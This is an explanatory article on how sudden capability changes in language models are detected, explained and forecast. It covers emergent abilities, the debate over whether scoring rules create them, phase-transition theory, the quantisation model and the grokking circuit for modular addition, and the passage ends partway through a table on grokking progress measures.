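# Explaining and anticipating sudden changes in AI models: internal components versus whole-model behaviour

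## What is being compared, and what counts as a sudden change?

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly improve gradually as developers train them for longer or build them larger, but some of their abilities and internal structures appear abruptly. Researchers try to explain and foresee these changes in two broad ways. They look inside the model for the components that changed, or they track measures of the whole model, such as its average error or its score on a test. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that if a dangerous ability can appear after a small increase in size or training, tests of an earlier version offer limited assurance that the finished model is safe.

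### How a language model is trained

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Its input is text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the parameters begin as random numbers and nobody adjusts them by hand. Programmers write only the training procedure, which runs the model on a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Each adjustment is called a step, and a large training run can take hundreds of thousands of steps and process trillions of tokens.

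The loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a single token, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was 50 per cent and about 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. Researchers average this over a large body of text the model was not trained on. The average falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power, but CSET notes that performance on individual tasks is choppier.

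During a training run, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and anyone who has them can later measure how the model changed. The results also depend on chance, because the model's starting values and the order of the training text are random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much of a result is luck. In one such comparison that Barez and colleagues cite, abilities generally appeared at similar stages across seeds, although a few runs went quite differently.

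Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token's position, the transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and every component reads from it and adds its output to it. Components called attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights, which sum to one, over that token and the ones before it. It then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the current position. Other components, called MLP blocks, transform the information at each position separately. Because the components' outputs add up, researchers can split the total into contributions and examine what each head supplied.

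A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation. The best-known example involves an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening on it, for example by switching off (ablating) one head and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

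### Parts and wholes, inside and outside

Suppose a model starts to close brackets correctly around training step 40,000. This change could have both a component-level explanation and a whole-model explanation. The component-level explanation would identify the heads that now attend from the end of a phrase back to the opening bracket, describe how they pass that information on, and show that the ability vanishes without them. The whole-model explanation would relate the change to a measure such as average loss, perhaps by showing that models of several sizes all acquire the ability at the same loss.

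The contrast between internal components and whole-model behaviour differs from the contrast between looking inside a model and looking at it from outside. Barez and colleagues distinguish behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box and uses only pairs of inputs and outputs, from mechanistic study, which examines the parameters and the activations, the intermediate values that the model computes on the way to an output. Some measurements that require looking inside a model still describe it as a whole. For example, computing the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared parameters, requires full access to the weights but combines them all into one number. The loss on one particular sentence, by contrast, can be measured without access to the internals, and it is far more specific than an average over billions of tokens.

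| | Summarises the whole model | Singles out a part or a case |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal: needs weights or activations** | Weight norm | Effect of switching off one attention head |
| **Behavioural: needs only outputs** | Average loss on held-out text | Loss on a single example |

The literature often conflates whether a metric is internal with whether it measures the model's parts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, lists weight norms and circuit ablations together as internal metrics. Both are internal, but only ablations provide evidence about parts. If weight norm were a better warning sign of some change than the loss, that would support looking inside the model, but it would not support analysing circuits.

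The bottom right corner of the table, which is easy to overlook, covers fine detail that researchers can observe without examining a model's weights. In one study that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers tracked the loss on one million individual held-out tokens through five training runs. The loss on single tokens rose and fell suddenly, at consistent points from run to run.

Some measures also fall between the whole model and its parts. The local learning coefficient, for instance, is an aggregate internal measure of the shape of the loss around the model's current parameters. It describes roughly how quickly the set of equally good nearby settings shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss shrinks. Researchers can compute it for the whole network or for only the parameters of a single head. When restricted to a single head, it is evidence about that head.

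### Four variables along which a change can be sudden

A sudden change, or transition, is a change in a model's behaviour or internals that is large relative to the change in training time, scale, data or prompt that produced it. This definition is loose, but it suits most of the research.

Zhao makes the dependence explicit with a definition. Take a series of models M indexed by some quantity s, a set of test questions D, and a scoring rule m that rates each answer between 0 and 1. The ability at s is the average score:

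A(s) = average over (x, y) in D of m(M at s, x, y)

where x is a question and y its correct answer. Anyone who reports a jump in A has to name the series, the questions and the scoring rule, because a different choice of any of them can produce a different curve.

With training time as the variable, s picks out successive checkpoints of one network, and it makes sense to ask what formed inside that network between two of them. Model scale is different. Each point on a scale curve is a separate network that someone trained from scratch, so the jump lies between models and no single model ever went through it. This is the setting in which the phrase "emergent ability" became common, for an ability reported as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. CSET points out that the word has an older meaning in the study of complex systems, where it describes wholes that are hard to understand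 by looking at their parts. (Some critics go on to argue that explaining such systems through their parts is a mistake in principle.)

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen body of text, and the variable is the amount or content of that text. Changing the prompt or sampling settings, by contrast, leaves every parameter unchanged. An explanation of a sudden change between two prompts therefore has to describe how one prompt activated an existing circuit that the other did not, since no new circuit could have formed in between.

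Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, recast the transformer as a model from physics and claim transitions along two of these variables. One is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is, and the other is the number of parameters, with a transition at roughly 7 billion. A user can cross the temperature threshold on a finished model in a second, but crossing the parameter threshold means training a new model. The 7 billion figure calls for some caution because what a model of a given size can do depends heavily on its training data.

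A forecast along one variable therefore does not tell us what will happen along another. A curve fitted to small models may correctly predict that a larger one will have some ability by the end of training, but not the step at which the ability will appear, or how a thousand fine-tuning examples or a better prompt would change a smaller model. For example, CSET notes that asking a model to work step by step can make it much better at mathematics without further training, so evaluations that don't use this technique will probably understate what the model can do.

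### Detecting, explaining and anticipating

Detecting a transition means establishing that it happened and where. This is difficult because the average loss can hide it. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly, but at different times because some skills are useful more often in the training text than others. Thousands of small, sudden drops in loss, scattered across training, would then add up to what looks like a gradual decline. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that nothing sudden happened. Conversely, some scoring rules can make steady progress look like a sudden jump in a test score.

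Explaining a transition means giving the reason for it, which can be done after the run is over, while anticipating it means predicting it before it happens. Many internal warning signals come from progress measures, quantities that change gradually as a mechanism forms and before the behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then compute them on the checkpoints saved earlier in the run. Such a signal is retrospective because the person who designed it already knew what was going to form. For a prospective signal, researchers fix the measure in advance and then test it on runs whose outcome is still unknown. According to the same survey, nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning is retrospective. It is also possible to forecast a transition without explaining it, since someone can extrapolate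 a curve successfully without knowing why it has its shape.

### Lead time and false alarms

A single success story cannot reveal a warning signal's lead time or its false alarms. Lead time is the training time between the warning and the event, and a false alarm is a warning on a run in which the ability never appears. An invented example shows how the two interact. Ten runs of 10,000 steps differ only in their seeds. Before they start, a researcher announces that a certain internal score passing 0.5 will count as a warning.

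| Run | Warning at step | Ability appears at step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 6,000 | Lead time 2,000 |
| 2 | 4,500 | 5,500 | Lead time 1,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 7,000 | Lead time 3,000 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 6,500 | Lead time 1,500 |
| 5 | 5,500 | 8,000 | Lead time 2,500 |
| 6 | 5,400 | 5,000 | Too late |
| 7 | 6,000 | Never | False alarm |
| 8, 9, 10 | None | Never | Correctly silent |

The rule catches five of the six events, with an average lead time of 2,000 steps, and gives a false alarm on one of the four runs without an event. A rule that uses no measurement and gives a warning at step 4,500 of every run catches all six events, with an average lead time of about 1,800 steps. On those six runs, it looks at least as good as the internal score. Its weakness shows only on runs 7 to 10, where it gives a false alarm every time.

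Researchers cannot distinguish these two rules if they study only runs in which the ability appeared. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would generally lengthen the lead times but add false alarms, so a researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the results can make either the lead times or the false-alarm count look good.

### Phase transitions and order parameters

Researchers often call sudden changes in AI models phase transitions, a term from physics. When water is heated from 99 °C to 101 °C at normal pressure, it turns to steam and its density drops by a factor of more than a thousand. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity being varied, and density is the order parameter, which distinguishes one phase from the other. Boiling is a first-order transition, meaning that the order parameter jumps. In a second-order transition, the order parameter starts to change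 at a definite point but does so continuously, as when cooling iron begins to magnetise.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a theoretical study of how a single attention head learns to copy the previous token, sets out why the difference matters for warning. Let m be the order parameter and S(m) a cost, such that the system settles where S is lowest. A simple second-order case is

S(m) = (r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴, with u positive.

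While r is positive, the lowest point is at m = 0. Once r turns negative, the lowest points are at m = ±√(−r/u), which move smoothly away from zero. As r approaches zero just before the change, the valley around m = 0 flattens and m fluctuates more and more widely, which an observer could detect as a precursor. In a first-order transition there are two separate valleys, and the system switches when the distant one becomes deeper. The valley it starts in need not flatten beforehand. For example, measuring the density of water at 99 °C would not reveal that it is about to drop sharply when the water boils.

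Strictly, either kind of transition exists only in the limit of a very large system. The relative weight of two competing valleys is exp(Λ × the difference in their depth), where Λ grows with the size of the system. If their depths differ by 0.01 and Λ = 10, the deeper valley is only about 1.1 times as likely as the other, so the switch is gradual. If Λ = 10,000, the ratio is about 10⁴³, and the switch is almost instantaneous. A change that is rapid but stays smooth however large the system becomes is called a crossover.

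For the copying task, *Phase Transitions in Attention* finds that a head using a simplified "linear" form of attention goes through a second-order transition at about 100 training sequences, followed by a crossover to copying. With softmax attention, the standard form in transformers, the paper finds a first-order transition at about 300 sequences. It concludes that the onset of copying under softmax attention is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities", meaning that the jump can't be foreseen by watching the order parameter. Its location can still be calculated in advance, at least for one head on one artificial task, using a formula from the theory that the trained networks followed closely. The control parameter is the amount of training data, with a separate network trained for each amount, so the result does not directly concern successive checkpoints of one run.

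Most uses of "phase transition" for AI models are looser than this. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes how the vocabulary carried over from physics, with training time, learning rate or model scale replacing temperature and something like accuracy replacing magnetisation. Zhao objects that a steep curve alone does not make a phase transition. He asks for an order parameter that tracks the mechanism and is distinct from the score being explained, and for a test of whether the change gets sharper or more stable under controlled changes in, say, width or data. Barez and colleagues deliberately use the term for any qualitative shift, without assuming that behaviour and internals change together or discontinuously. That convention is reasonable, but it makes the term less useful for forecasting. If a study specifies neither an order parameter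 nor a limit, calling the change a phase transition gives no reason to expect a precursor or to rule one out.

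## Does a jump in performance mean a jump inside the model?

A sudden jump in a model's test score does not necessarily mean that something inside the model changed just as suddenly. A score can jump while every part of the model develops gradually, and the average loss can fall smoothly while the model abruptly picks up one skill after another. The best-known dispute about sudden changes, over emergent abilities, began with test scores.

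### Scores that stay flat and then rise

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered results from many earlier studies of large models. They defined emergent abilities as those present only in larger models, and added that nobody could have predicted them just by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

Their main graphs cover eight tasks and five families of models, and plot score against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The researchers used few-shot prompting, which means the prompt contained a few solved examples and the model received no further training. On all eight tasks, scores stay close to the level of random guessing over a wide range of compute and then climb well above it.

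| Task | Model family | Compute at which scores clearly exceed chance | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers, multiplying 2-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2 × 10²² operations | 13 billion |
| The same arithmetic | LaMDA | 10²³ | 68 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla | 3–5 × 10²³ | 70–280 billion |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering | Gopher | 5 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
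| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

GPT-3 needed about a fifth of the compute that LaMDA needed for the same arithmetic, so the threshold depends on the model family as well as the task. Wei and colleagues make the same point and expect better training data to lower the threshold.

The Word in Context results show that a flat line on a graph of scores against model size is weak evidence of a limit in a model's design. GPT-3's developers found that even their largest model did no better than chance on this test, and suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. PaLM had the same basic design, but its score rose well above chance when Google went from 62 billion parameters to 540 billion. There was no model between those sizes, so we can't tell from the graph whether the rise was sudden or spread over the whole ninefold increase.

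Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring might be responsible, since a rule that gives no credit for partly correct answers could make a series of small improvements look like a jump. On six of the tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They still thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

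### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring rule is the main cause of sudden jumps in performance. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for anything else, so the average score is p¹⁰. The average number of wrong tokens is 10(1 − p).

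| Probability that each token is right | Average exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 11 percentage points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.95, half as large an increase, adds 49.

To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

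loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative

Since the loss is −log p, the probability of getting one token right is exp(−loss(N)), and the probability of getting all L tokens right is exp(−L × loss(N)). On a long answer, the score therefore stays near zero until the loss per token falls to around 1/L, even though the loss has been falling steadily.

Small test sets make the flat part look flatter. At p = 0.50 the model answers about one question in a thousand perfectly, so it will score exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. Someone who saw that score would conclude that the model can't do the task at all.

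Multiple-choice scoring can also make gradual improvement look sudden, because the model gets full marks if it gives the correct option the highest probability and no marks otherwise. If its probability for the correct option rises from 0.20 to 0.24, the score may not change, but a further rise to 0.28 may change the score from zero to one. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, registers both improvements.

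Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores jumped with model size when the answer was four or five digits long. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and scores improved steadily instead. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. The exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p to the power L implies.

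A rough calculation gives a similar result for another well-known case, three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports accuracy of 1 per cent with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. Accuracy therefore rises by about 6 points per doubling of size at first and about 19 later, which looks like an acceleration. If we treat each answer as three independent digits and take cube roots, the accuracy per digit is about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. The gain is then about 19 points per doubling at first and 13 later, so the acceleration disappears. However, the digits are not really independent, and three models are too few to show a trend reliably.

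For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published scores. They examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests, using a list of claimed emergent abilities that a co-author of the 2022 paper had compiled by hand. Only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics produced any claimed emergent ability, and exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claims. That figure is weaker evidence if BIG-Bench uses those two metrics for most of its tests anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues could test Google's LaMDA models more directly because the models' outputs were available. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, its Brier score improved smoothly.

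They also deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly with size when the researchers measured the average error per image. When they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the same networks appeared to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed the same effect when a set of images counted as correct only if every image in it was classified correctly.

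The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, and the GPT-3 experiments are good evidence that the metric created the jumps in arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues note that language models may still have emergent abilities that their analysis doesn't explain away. A sharp metric can also be useful. A computer program with one wrong token may not run at all, so for someone who needs working programs, the jump in exact match matters more than the underlying smooth curve. The smooth curve gives a better chance of predicting the jump, and a later section covers how well that works on real benchmarks.

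Their argument is also only about outputs. A steadily rising p could come from gradual change inside the model, or just as well from a series of abrupt changes, such as learning to carry a digit, that affect different questions at different model sizes and average out.

### Abilities that stay at chance under smoother metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied that some thresholds remain whichever metric is used. They plotted performance against pre-training loss, the loss in the main phase of training on general text, instead of model size. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger model trained on less, so loss allows a fairer comparison of what models have learned.

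The researchers trained more than 30 models from scratch with the same text, tokenizer and architecture. They trained three of these, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested checkpoints saved about every 43 billion tokens. They trained another 28, with between 300 million and 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The tests used six English and six Chinese datasets.

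On every dataset, models with the same loss had about the same score, whatever their size. On eight of the datasets, including tests of reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. All 28 of the models trained on less text finished close to chance on these four.

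Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability the models gave the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score improved before that point, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 0.25: (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that starts out confidently wrong can reach 0.75 by becoming less confident, without knowing any more answers. So a smoothly improving Brier score doesn't always mean that an ability is growing.

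From these results they propose a new definition, on which an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. A threshold in size follows from a threshold in loss. With the amount of text fixed, the loss of a model with N parameters is roughly

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^a

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, and N₀ and a are positive constants. If the ability appears when the loss falls below η, it appears in models larger than N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/a). More training text lowers the loss at every size and so moves this point, which would explain why some small models do well on tasks that were once thought to need large ones.

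This is a strong reply to the claim that metrics explain everything, but the researchers checked continuous metrics only on the two multiple-choice exams. GSM8K requires several steps of calculation and scores only the final answer, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation could still account for the flat start of its curve. Du and colleagues also found that scores start to improve at a threshold and then climb gradually, which is weaker evidence of a sudden event inside the model than a sudden jump in scores would be.

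The loss threshold of 2.2 is also specific to their models. Loss depends on the tokenizer and the mixture of training text, so another developer's models might start to beat chance at a different value. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) gives some support to the general idea that abilities appear at a particular loss, though in a very different setting. It describes small models that learn to recall a sequence from earlier in their input and continue it. Larger models acquired these abilities after fewer training examples, but models of all sizes acquired them at about the same loss, apart from the smallest model on one ability.

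Du and colleagues' thresholds are whole-model explanations because loss summarises the whole model. They predict when mathematics scores will start to rise in the researchers' family of models, but they don't show which circuits make that possible, or whether those circuits formed at a loss of 2.2 or had been developing long before.

### Jumps that depend on the seed

Each point on a typical scaling graph is one training run, or the average of a few. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, showed that plotting so few runs can make a threshold appear even when the metric is continuous. They trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes the results fell into two groups, with some runs generalising well to the longer numbers and others failing.

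As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Suppose that 30, 45, 60 and 75 per cent of runs succeed at four successive sizes. The most common outcome changes from failure to success between the second size and the third, although the share rises by the same 15 points at every step. A researcher with one run per size could see a jump at any of the steps, or none. In a simpler counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that, with the same data and training settings, scores jumped with size for one random seed and rose almost in a straight line for another.

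The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the split. Models also needed a minimum size to generalise. Those with one layer never did, however wide they were, and successful runs first appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied the width. Models had to be larger still before most runs succeeded, so someone with a single run at each size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

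To test larger models, the researchers took Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. With 10 per cent, they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25 per cent or above. With more than 20 per cent, all of them scored around chance or better. The copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not split at 10 per cent. The losses on the answers also formed two groups.

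Resetting the top of a finished model takes less compute than training it again from scratch, but the runs probably differ less than independent ones would. The two groups also differ mainly in a modest skill, answering in the right format, since a score near zero on a four-option test means that the model isn't producing valid answers. Du and colleagues' models already scored 25 per cent, which is chance level, before their threshold, so the two MMLU results concern different stages of learning.

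Zhao and colleagues conclude that each model either knows a given concept or doesn't. They infer this claim about the inside of the model from two clusters of outputs. The inference is reasonable, and comparing circuits in the successful and unsuccessful runs would test it.

As of 2026 the dispute has narrowed but is not settled. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling but do not eliminate it, citing Du and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues for the irregularity that remains. They also adopt, as a working assumption, a broader version of Du and colleagues' main finding, that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities even if their architectures differ.

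Some researchers think the argument about curves is beside the point. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases in which a model both succeeds at a task and forms a new, simpler internal representation that explains the success, whether or not the change is abrupt. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, likewise argues that debates about metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is, and calls for more attention to changes inside the network. Neither proposal establishes whether those internal changes are sudden. To find out, it helps to study a network simple enough to solve exactly.

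### Slow growth behind a sudden drop in loss

*Exact Solutions to the Nonlinear Dynamics of Learning in Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies networks in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. A two-layer network of this kind can't compute anything that a one-layer network couldn't, but it learns very differently.

The training data contain patterns, such as "things with wings tend to have feathers", and each pattern has a strength s that depends on how strongly it links inputs to outputs. Let a(t) be the strength with which the network has learned one pattern by time t. A signal has to pass through both layers, so if each layer carries the pattern with weight w, then a = w². Training adjusts the weight in one layer at a rate proportional to the remaining error, s − a, and to the weight in the other layer, because a layer has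 little effect on the output if the other layer barely transmits its signal. This gives

τ dw/dt = w(s − w²)

where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. Since da/dt = 2w dw/dt,

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

When a is tiny, it grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth from a very low base. When a approaches s, the growth stops. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a(0) − 1) × exp(−2st/τ))

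The pattern reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a(0) − 1). With s = 1 and a(0) = 0.001, this happens at about 3.45τ. The loss on the pattern is proportional to the squared error (s − a)².

| Time | Strength a | Fall in loss since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0% |
| 1τ | 0.007 | 1.3% |
| 2τ | 0.052 | 10% |
| 3τ | 0.29 | 49% |
| 4τ | 0.75 | 94% |
| 5τ | 0.96 | 99.8% |

At about 1.73τ, half the time needed to reach half strength, the pattern has grown about thirtyfold, from 0.001 to 0.031, but the loss has fallen by only about 6 per cent. Most of the drop in loss comes between 2τ and 4τ. The same equation governs the network throughout, even though a graph of the loss looks like a plateau followed by a sudden drop. The plateau occurs because each layer's rate of learning depends on the strength of the other, and both start weak. With only one layer, the equation would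 be τ da/dt = s − a, and the loss would fall quickly from the start.

This makes an early warning possible in principle. Suppose a researcher can measure *a* directly and finds that it grows by a factor of 7.34 between the start and 1τ. During the early, exponential phase, the logarithm of this factor is about 2*s*, so *s* is about 1.0. The formula then puts the half-strength point at about 3.46τ, within 1 per cent of the true value. The warning comes nearly 2.5τ before that point, when the loss on the pattern has fallen by just 1.3 per cent.

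Measuring the pattern directly has a practical advantage over using the loss, because it removes everything else that contributes to the loss. In a noiseless network with a single pattern of known strength s, anyone could calculate a from the loss, which is (s − a)². But the loss of a real model combines many patterns and fluctuates from one batch of text to the next. If this pattern accounted for a hundredth of the total loss, the fall at 1τ would be about 0.013 per cent of the total, which would be very hard to notice.

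To measure it, though, researchers have to know which pattern to look for. In the two-layer linear network, they can calculate the patterns and their strengths from the training data before training begins. Language models have no comparable list, so researchers usually derive progress measures from a fully formed mechanism they have already analysed. The best-known examples come from grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data, and from the formation of induction heads. Later sections describe both.

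When the linear network has several patterns to learn, it learns them at different times. With the same starting strength of 0.001, a pattern with s = 0.5 reaches half its final strength at about 6.2τ, and one with s = 0.25 at about 11τ. The total loss therefore falls in steps, one for each pattern. With thousands of patterns, the steps would blend into a slope.

### Many sudden gains behind a smooth loss curve

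In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models learn in this way. This is the theory mentioned earlier, in which models abruptly learn many separate skills, called quanta. In the theory's simplest form, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. Each piece of text requires one skill, and having it lowers the loss on that text by a fixed amount.

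The smooth curve comes from an assumption about frequencies. Number the skills from the most to the least often needed, and suppose that the share of text that needs skill k is

p(k) = C × k^−(α+1)

with α positive and C chosen so that the shares add up to one. A network that has learned the first n skills still pays the extra loss on all the text that needs a later skill. Its excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of a network with every skill, is therefore proportional to the sum of p(k) over all k greater than n. When n is large, an integral approximates the sum:

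∫ from n to ∞ of C × k^−(α+1) dk = (C/α) × n^−α

If the number of skills that a network can hold is proportional to its number of parameters N, the excess loss falls as N^−α, where α is one less than the exponent of the skill frequencies. Schaeffer and colleagues assume this kind of power law when they argue that learning is gradual, but here it comes entirely from abrupt gains.

The excess loss falls more slowly with training data than with parameters. Suppose that a network needs m examples of a skill to learn it. Of D training examples, about D × p(k) involve skill k, so the last skill learned, n, satisfies D × p(n) = m. This means that n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and substituting this into the excess loss gives D^(−α/(α+1)). This holds as long as the network has room for more skills. With α = 1, for example, ten times as many parameters would cut the excess loss to a tenth, while ten times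 as much data would cut it to about a third.

Each step in the average loss soon becomes too small to see. Learning the next skill after the first n removes about α/n of the remaining excess loss. With α = 1 and 100 skills learned, the next one removes about 1 per cent of it, and with 10,000 learned it removes about 0.01 per cent. On the text that needs that skill, however, the excess loss disappears. Learning would therefore look gradual in the average loss but sudden in the loss on selected examples.

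A smooth power law in the loss isn't evidence for this theory over its rivals, since gradual learning could produce the same curve. Examining the individual losses that make up the average is a better test. The study described in the previous section, which tracked a million individual tokens through training, found sudden rises and falls at consistent points, as we should expect if at least some skills arrive abruptly. Continuous metrics on a whole benchmark can't settle the question, because a benchmark that draws on many skills would average out their jumps, as the total loss does.

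The quantisation model offers one way to predict when a network will learn a skill without watching the skill form. If a skill is needed once in every million tokens and takes 10,000 examples to learn, the network should acquire it after about 10 billion tokens. This estimate depends on how often the skill is needed in the training text, and can't be read from the smooth loss curve. To make it, researchers have to identify the skill beforehand, count how often it is needed, and estimate how many examples it takes to learn, perhaps by measuring how long similar skills took in a smaller model.

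## What explains grokking, the parts of the network or its overall state?

In grokking, a neural network fits its training data early but keeps failing on new examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get them right. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on problems such as modular arithmetic. These networks are small enough for researchers to retrain them hundreds of times and examine every part, so grokking has attracted both kinds of explanation. Some researchers attribute the delay to a circuit that forms slowly in the network, and others to the overall size of the network's weights.

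### How a small transformer learned to add

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed component-level account. The network's task was modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. With 113 in place of 12, the network received two numbers, a and b, from 0 to 112, and had to give the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

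The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained it for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The network soon got every training pair right, but it failed on most unseen pairs until around epoch 10,000.

By examining the weights of the finished network, Nanda and colleagues found that it treats numbers as angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network first turns a into the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and does the same for b. Its attention heads and MLP block then combine the two points in a way that matches these identities:

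cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give each possible answer c a score, or logit, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which is when c is the right answer.

With only one value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, just below the right answer's score of 1. The network widens this gap by adding up the scores from five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on frequency 14 but −0.99 on frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

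Interventions on the network support this account. Keeping only the components of the logits at the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the discarded part had been slightly worsening the predictions. Removing any one key frequency raised the loss considerably. Blocking the directions through which the MLP block passes on the key frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

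### Progress measures taken from the finished circuit

Nanda and colleagues then computed two progress measures across training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the key-frequency components of its logits. It falls as the trigonometric circuit becomes able to solve the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they remove only those components. It rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit instead of memorised answers.

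| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

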